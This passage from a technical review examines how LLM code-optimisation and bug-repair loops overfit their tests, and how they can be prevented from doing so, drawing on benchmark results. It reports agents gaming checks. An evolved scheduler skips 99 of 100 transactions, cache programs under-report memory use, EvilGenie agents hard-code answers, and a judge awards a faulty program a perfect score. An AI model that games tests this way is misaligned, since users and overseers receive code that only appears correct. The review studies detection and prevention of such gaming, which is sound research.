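Ahmed and colleagues also gave the loop the developers' own tests for each bug, which normally served as held-out tests. Of the patches that passed these, 13 of 223 from Claude (5.8%) and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o (11.3%) broke behaviour that the project's older tests covered. These rates are far below the earlier ones, which suggests that poor visible tests caused much of the original problem. But the rates are not quite comparable, because the developers' tests can no longer reveal overfitting once they are visible, which leaves only the older tests to catch it. Even with the developers' tests, Claude fixed only 14 more bugs, about 3% of the total.

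### More searches and rarer shortcuts

A search can grow by restarting many times as well as by running longer. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each, with 200 steps per run. One task is to schedule 100 transactions so that they all finish as early as possible. The validity check confirms that a schedule repeats no transaction, but not that it includes all 100.

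In two of 40 runs, a system called AdaEvolve produced a program that schedules one transaction and skips the other 99. The program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. At that rate, a single run has a 5% chance of producing it. Picking the highest-scoring of ten runs drawn at random from the 40 would select this program 44% of the time, and picking from 20 would select it 76% of the time. This matches the earlier calculations for a rare shortcut that beats every correct program.

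The fault in OpenEvolve's best program was less obvious, because it completed two of the three workloads and skipped about 45 transactions in the other. The third system, EvoX, ranked last, but its best program was the only one that scheduled every transaction.

Extra runs mattered more than extra steps here. AdaEvolve reached its best result on this task within 40 steps, so the shortcut appeared early in those runs. Testing the program on new workloads would not have exposed the shortcut if the results had gone through the same incomplete check.

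Some faults have little to do with the length of a search. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a 50-step evolutionary search for rules that decide what a computer keeps in its cache. The resulting programs appeared to beat a simple baseline by 3% to 5.1%, partly because they reported using less memory than they did. All 50 programs, including the earliest, had this fault, and the evaluator did not penalize it.

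### When public gains carried over

Choosing programs by their public score can also lead to real improvement. Imajuku and colleagues gave four models up to four hours on each of 40 contest problems. After every attempt, the model saw its results on 50 public inputs, and the program with the highest public score became the final submission. One model wrote more than 100 programs per problem. Imajuku and colleagues scored the final submission on a private evaluation and converted that score to a "performance" figure based on how the program would have ranked in the original contest. The human average is 1,260.

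| Model | Stopped at the first valid program | After up to four hours of revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1,217 |
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1,520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1,352 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 760 | 1,220 |

All four gained more than 400 points. A search that had only fitted the 50 public inputs could not have produced these gains. Imajuku and colleagues don't directly compare public and private scores, so the public scores may have risen more, but the longer search was still clearly worthwhile.

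Imajuku and colleagues got better results with a larger search. Their agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write about 1,000 programs per problem and judged them on 50 inputs. Its average score on ten problems was 1,879, compared with 1,264 for a version that revised one program at a time with the same advice on algorithms. They submitted its solution for one past contest to the contest website, where its score would have placed fifth. An earlier version of the agent placed 154th in a live contest. These results come from single runs with models that are now old.

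This is probably partly because the same software generated the public and private inputs, so what worked on one set tended to work on the other. The scorer also checks each answer and calculates its value directly, so a program that merely looks correct is less likely to score well.

This seems to conflict with the hacking rates of 33% to 56% that Zhao and colleagues found on problems from the same benchmark. But an average can rise while some problems show no gain, and the number of public inputs may have differed. The benchmark has a smaller version with ten problems and only five public inputs each. If Zhao and colleagues used that version, the random error in their public scores would have been about three times as large as with 50 inputs, making a search more likely to pick a program that scored well by chance.

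Even in the experiment by Imajuku and colleagues, some programs passed the public tests but failed the private ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes tuned a program to use almost all of the time allowed, such as 1.98 of 2 seconds. Small variations in running time then pushed a few private runs over the limit, and under the contest rules the whole submission scored zero. If one run in 100 exceeds the limit, a program has about a 60% chance of passing 50 public inputs, but a 22% chance of passing 150 private ones.

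More recent results on speed are also encouraging. Liu and colleagues gave 16 agents eight hours on each of 32 scientific programs. The agents could run a public test, usually with two inputs, as often as they liked, and a private test with about four inputs decided the final score. Of the 512 final results, 472 were correct on the private test, and 346 of those were at least 1.25 times as fast as the original. Claude Sonnet 5.5 met both criteria on all 32 programs.

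A provider's safety system stopped three of the 40 unsuccessful runs, so at most 37 final programs, or about 7%, could have passed the public test and failed the private one. The public tests were demanding despite having so few inputs. For example, the test for a simulation of air flowing around a wing rebuilds the program, runs the full simulation and compares the results with reference solutions.

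The private test is less likely to catch rare errors. In most tasks, its inputs include the public ones, leaving about two that the agent has not seen. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs would pass both about 90% of the time.

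## Ways to keep the loop from fitting its tests

A loop that speeds up an existing program can create new tests by running the original on any valid input, instead of relying on a small fixed set. The original's output is the right answer by definition. In the opening example, one unsorted list could be enough to show that the binary search is wrong.

New tests help more if the loop redraws them every round. Suppose a faulty candidate is wrong on 5% of inputs. It has a 36% chance of passing 20 random tests, and if it passes, it will keep passing for as long as the loop reuses those tests. If the loop instead draws 20 new tests each round and also runs them on the candidate it has kept, the faulty candidate has only a 0.004% chance of passing all ten of the first ten rounds.

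### Running the slow program to get the answers

Ye, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization*, use the slow program in this way to repair rewrites that a model has already made. Their method, anchor verification, has three stages:

1. A model explains what the slow program does and writes test inputs for it, including boundary cases.
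2. Software runs the slow program on these inputs, discards any that don't match the input format, and records the outputs for the rest.
3. Software runs the fast program on the resulting tests. If it fails, the model sees the error and revises it.

The team tested this on 978 C++ benchmark programs that a specially trained Qwen2.5-Coder 32B had rewritten for speed. Before revision, 61.6% of the rewrites passed the benchmark's own tests, which the revision stage does not use. The table shows the percentage that passed after DeepSeek-V3 revised them.

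| What guided the revision | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's line-by-line explanation of the code | 65.6 | – | – |
| Tests written entirely by the model | 69.5 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Inputs from the model, outputs predicted by the model in a separate step | 70.9 | – | – |
| Inputs from the model, outputs from the slow program | 74.5 | 77.8 | 79.2 |

The last two rows differ only in where the outputs came from. About 16% of the predicted outputs were wrong, and replacing them with real ones saved about 36 more programs. Rounds two to five also helped more with real outputs, adding 4.7 percentage points when the outputs came from the slow program and 2.0 when the model wrote the tests entirely. In Python, one round of anchor verification raised the share of correct rewrites from 89.3% to 95.4%.

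This is good evidence that a slow program is a better source of answers than a model. It is weaker evidence about fresh tests, because the published method builds one set of tests per program and keeps it for all rounds.

The method took about 23 seconds per program with GPT-4o, including less than half a second running code. A very slow original program would take longer, and Ye and colleagues suggest discarding inputs that exceed a time limit. That would leave mostly small inputs, and some errors, such as the overflow in Bentley's binary search, appear only on large ones. The discarded inputs, like the stress inputs described earlier, may also be the ones that best show differences in speed.

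Repair can fail even with better tests. After five rounds, about a fifth of the programs were still wrong. In a sample of 100 rewrites that failed the benchmark's tests, 53 computed the wrong thing, 31 had the right logic but the wrong input or output format, and 16 did not compile, which any test would have exposed.

### When a generated test is wrong

An input can pass a format check and still be invalid. For example, the slow and fast programs for finding an unpaired number give different answers for 4, 1, 1, 1, a correctly formatted list that the task description rules out. If a model generated that list as a test, the loop would reject a correct program or prompt the model to handle lists that can never occur, which might make the program slower.

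Du et al. and Yang et al. reduced this risk by discarding inputs on which several accepted solutions disagreed. A loop with only one slow program has no other solutions to compare, so it needs a precise statement of which inputs are valid. If a task has more than one right answer, the loop also needs a way to compare answers, because a fast program may correctly return a different answer from the slow one.

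Faulty tests can also encourage overfitting, because when no genuine solution can pass a test, hard-coding the answer may be the only way to pass it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three coding agents 154 contest problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. In nine of the problems, some tests broke the problem's rules or accepted only one of several valid answers. The agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems, but in only 4 of 435 attempts at the others.

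### Tests without a slow program

A model that writes a program from a description has no slow version to run. LLM4EFFI, by Ye and colleagues, has the model write 20 tests and runs them on candidate programs based on five different algorithm plans. If every candidate passes a test, the system keeps that test. If any candidate fails it, the model checks the test against the task description and discards it if the two conflict. Candidates that fail the remaining tests get one revision, and the system submits the candidate that passes the most tests.

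The next table gives pass@1 on EvalPerf for the full system and two variants.

| Version | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed first, then tests and revision | 87.3% | 90.7% |
| Speed only, with the model choosing the final program | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Tests and revision first, then speed | 70.3% | 79.7% |

The second row shows that the self-written tests helped, although it doesn't separate their use in revision from their use in choosing a program. Ye and colleagues explain the third row by saying that fixing correctness first limits the model's search for efficient algorithms. A simpler explanation for the drop in correctness is that this variant doesn't test the program after the last change for speed. Any loop can easily avoid that mistake by running the tests again after that change.

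This method's weakness is that the same model writes the programs and the tests. If it misreads the task, all five candidates and the expected output may share the error. The system would then accept the faulty test because every candidate passes it. In Hajizadeh and Jana's re-run, LLM4EFFI scored lower on correctness than a single plain request with two of three models, so its benefit may depend on the model and set-up. *MineValiCoder* (2026) also filters generated tests before revision. Some faulty tests remain, so it checks programs and tests against each other again when it chooses the final program.

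### Counterexamples and proof

Random tests may miss a rare error, however many the loop draws. A superoptimiser, which searches for the fastest sequence of machine instructions that does the same job as a given one, can avoid this by combining tests with proof. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes one called STOKE, which does not use a language model. STOKE makes random changes to a program, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two, and runs the result on 32 tests by default. The original program supplies the expected outputs.

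Any candidate that passes all the tests goes to a validator, which translates the candidate and the original program into logical formulas. It then uses a theorem prover to check whether any starting state would make their results differ. If no such state exists, the programs are equivalent. If the prover finds one, STOKE adds this counterexample to the tests. Each new test therefore catches an error in a real candidate that the earlier tests missed. Schkufza and colleagues report that the tests reliably predict the validator's answer after few failed validations.

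The tests are still necessary because the system could run almost 500,000 of them per second but fewer than 100 validations. In one case, it started with 116 lines of unoptimised code for a multiplication routine used in cryptography and found an 11-instruction version. The new version was 1.6 times as fast as the output of a standard compiler with full optimisation, and the validator proved it equivalent to the original.

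STOKE handles only sequences of instructions without loops, and in these experiments it considered rewrites of at most 50 instructions. A loop may run any number of times, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs with loops are equivalent. The validator also treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown operation and uses only the fact that equal inputs give equal results. It may therefore fail to prove that multiplying a number by two is the same as adding it to itself. This can make the validator reject a correct program, but does not make it accept a wrong one.

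Most of the large speedups described so far come from changing loops, which STOKE cannot handle. A bounded checker, like the one Anupam and colleagues used, covers loops for inputs up to a chosen size. It could find the error in the binary search with a two-element list, because the search fails to find 1 in the list [2, 1]. But it proves nothing about larger inputs.

### What the model sees

Another option is to keep the tests but hide them from the model. Telling the model not to use them is easier but does not work well. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models 148 hard programming tasks, with none, about half, or all of the tests in the prompt. In two further versions, they showed the tests but told the models not to use them to write their code. The table gives pass@1 on the full set of tests.

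| Model | No tests | Half | Half, "do not use" | All | All, "do not use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3 | 41.2 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 42.6 | 39.9 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6 | 29.7 | 31.1 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5 | 29.1 | 27.0 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 | 49.2 | 52.4 |

Telling the models not to use the tests made little difference to their scores. When the prompt included all the tests, four of the five models scored slightly higher with that instruction than without it.

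The instruction changed what some models wrote. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted the lines that differed between the program each model wrote with tests visible and the one it wrote without them. For Phi-4, 39 lines differed when it saw half of the tests, and 16 when it also got the instruction. But seeing the tests left the number of non-comment lines almost unchanged, at about 30, so many of the extra lines were probably comments. GPT-5 nano's programs changed about as much with the instruction as without it.

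These scores do not show that the models overfitted. When a model saw all the tests, the same tests scored its program, so a program that stored the answers would have counted as a success. When it saw half, its program still had to pass the hidden half, so the additional successes were not overfitted to the visible tests. Hiding tests can also deprive the model of useful information that a short description may leave out, such as the exact format of an answer.

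The benefit of hiding tests is also uncertain. Hiding them did not clearly reduce overfitting in the bug-repair study by Ahmed and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues asked the model to review its own search, but this had no consistent effect either.

### What training rewards

Developers who train a model to revise code can hide some tests from it and still use them in the reward. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, give the model up to three attempts at each contest problem. After a failed attempt, it sees the results of the public tests. When a program passes these tests or the attempts run out, software also runs the private tests, and the reward for the final program is

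+1 if it passes every public and private test, and −1 if it fails any of them.

A response without valid code receives a further penalty of 0.2. If the model copies expected outputs from the feedback into its next program, that program may pass the public tests, but it will probably fail the private ones and receive −1. A reward based on public tests alone would give it +1. Gehring and colleagues use two sets of tests to avoid rewarding such copying, and because a small public set makes each round faster.

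They then tested the models on 165 different problems. The table shows the percentage solved with three attempts.

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Feedback made almost no difference before training, but afterwards it added about 6 points to the small model's score and 10 to the large one's. The gains carried over to HumanEval+, where the models got feedback from the original tests and were scored on the added ones. With feedback, the large model's score there rose from 75.0% to 80.4%.

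These results show that training can teach a model to use test results in ways that also work on hidden tests, but not how much of the gain came from including private tests in the reward. Including them also means they are no longer held out for the training problems, so a fair evaluation needs other problems, which this one used.

RLEF rewards correctness, not speed. A version for speeding up code could add a speed bonus only when a program passes every test, which would avoid the trade-off between speed and correctness in Afterburner's reward. RLEF also took a lot of training, with 8,000 to 12,000 updates on more than 12,000 problems.

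### What the loop accepts

A strict acceptance rule keeps a new candidate only if it measures faster than the current one. *Improving Code Efficiency with Iterative Refinement using LLMs* (2026) reports that such rules are sensitive to timing noise and prone to overfitting the tests the loop has seen. The paper introduces ICER, a system with a looser rule that puts correctness first and allows more exploration. This rule is meant to balance correctness and speed better on unseen tests.

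Timing noise may help explain why a strict rule favours wrong programs. One unusually fast timing of the current program can make the rule reject a correct candidate that is only slightly faster, while an incorrect candidate that skips half the work will still beat the recorded time.

More careful timing reduces the problem but takes time. In their study of energy use, Emami and colleagues averaged each measurement over 60 runs and paused for 15 seconds between runs. If a loop did this, the pauses alone would take almost 15 minutes per candidate, or about a day for 100 candidates.

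STOKE shows how a loose rule can work without lowering the standard for the final program. Each candidate has a cost that combines wrong output bits with estimated running time. STOKE always moves to a cheaper candidate, and it moves to one that costs d more with probability

exp(−0.1 d).

It therefore accepts an increase of 10 about 37% of the time and an increase of 50 less than 1% of the time. The search can pass through slower or even incorrect programs to reach a better one, but only a program that passes the correctness check can become the answer. A language-model loop can similarly continue from any promising candidate while keeping the best passing ones in a pool. Hajizadeh and Jana use such a pool to protect good programs from bad revisions.

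### Finding overfitted programs afterwards

If prevention fails, the user can still examine the final program. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues compared several ways to do this. They held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. Language-model judges read the problem and the submitted code, and other software checked for changes to the test files. People then reviewed the programs that any of these methods flagged.

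The three agents used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and submitted 462 programs in total. Of these, 14 passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers classified them as follows:

- Seven contained hard-coded answers.
- Three used a heuristic that works on many inputs but does not solve the general problem.
- Three were honest attempts that were too slow.
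- One was an honest attempt that missed an edge case.

Gabor and colleagues count the last four as false alarms because they were looking for attempts to cheat the tests. Under the definition used here, all 14 programs are overfitted, and a loop should reject them.

The held-out tests also missed some wrong programs. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every visible and held-out test because neither set covered the cases where the solutions fail. Random splits often have this weakness. Someone had to read the code to find these errors.

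The judges did well at that. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 gave one false alarm and missed none of the known cases, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four. These results rest on only 12 known cases across all the problems. People also reviewed few of the unflagged programs, so the figures probably leave out any error that every automatic method missed.

Judges may also do worse on larger programs. Gabor and colleagues cite another benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, where judges were much less reliable on bugs from real projects than on contest problems. The loop can also overfit to a judge inside it, as in the interval-merging experiment, where the judge gave a faulty program a perfect score. It is safer to run held-out tests first, because they take little compute, and then have a judge or a person read only the program that the loop has chosen. A program that passes the held-out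 tests still needs that reading.

### Why a held-out set wears out

If the final program fails a held-out test and the loop is sent back to find another, that test becomes a visible test, because the loop has used its result. The table shows the probability that at least one faulty candidate passes every held-out test, assuming each is wrong on a different, independent 5% of inputs.

| Faulty candidates checked | 20 held-out tests | 100 held-out tests |
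|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 99% | 6% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 45% |

A hundred tests are strong evidence about one program chosen in advance, but much weaker evidence about a program that passed after 99 others had failed, even if the model learned nothing from those failures.

Overfitting can grow with no obvious sign when later choices depend on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of −1 or 1. No method can predict such labels correctly more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63%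 on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%.

A short calculation gives the same figure. Each attribute that the analyst keeps has, by chance, a correlation of about 0.015 with the label in the held-out set. The sum of 500 such attributes averages 7.6 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 22, which is enough to get 63% of the held-out labels right. Each check of the held-out set revealed very little, but the classifier combined 500 of these chance correlations.

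Dwork and colleagues also show how to limit the damage. One approach is to count the ways in which the answers so far could have turned out. If there are K possible sequences of answers, they can lead the loop to at most K different next programs, leaving aside its own random choices. If each faulty program has probability β of passing, the probability that the loop arrives at one that passes is at most

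K × β.

With 200 held-out tests and programs that are wrong on at least 5% of inputs, β is at most 0.0035%. After 20 checks that could each pass or fail, K is about a million and the bound is useless. If the loop must stop using the set after two failures, K is only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, and the bound is 0.74%. A held-out set therefore lasts longer if the loop receives only pass-or-fail results from it and uses it only when the program is likely to pass.

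Their other approach, an algorithm called Thresholdout, is for average scores. It compares the score on the training set with the score on the held-out set. If the difference is within a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the held-out score is close to it. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63% result. With a large enough held-out set, Thresholdout can answer a very large number of questions, provided few of them reveal overfitting.

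Thresholdout is less suitable for deciding whether a program is correct. The simulation used a threshold of 0.04, so a program that passed every visible test and 97% of the held-out tests could get the same score as one that passed them all. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the held-out tests are random draws from the inputs that matter, which is seldom true of a test suite.

A simpler option for a loop that starts from a working program is to replace its held-out tests each time it uses them to make a decision. It can treat the used tests as visible and build a new held-out set by running the original, slow program on new inputs.
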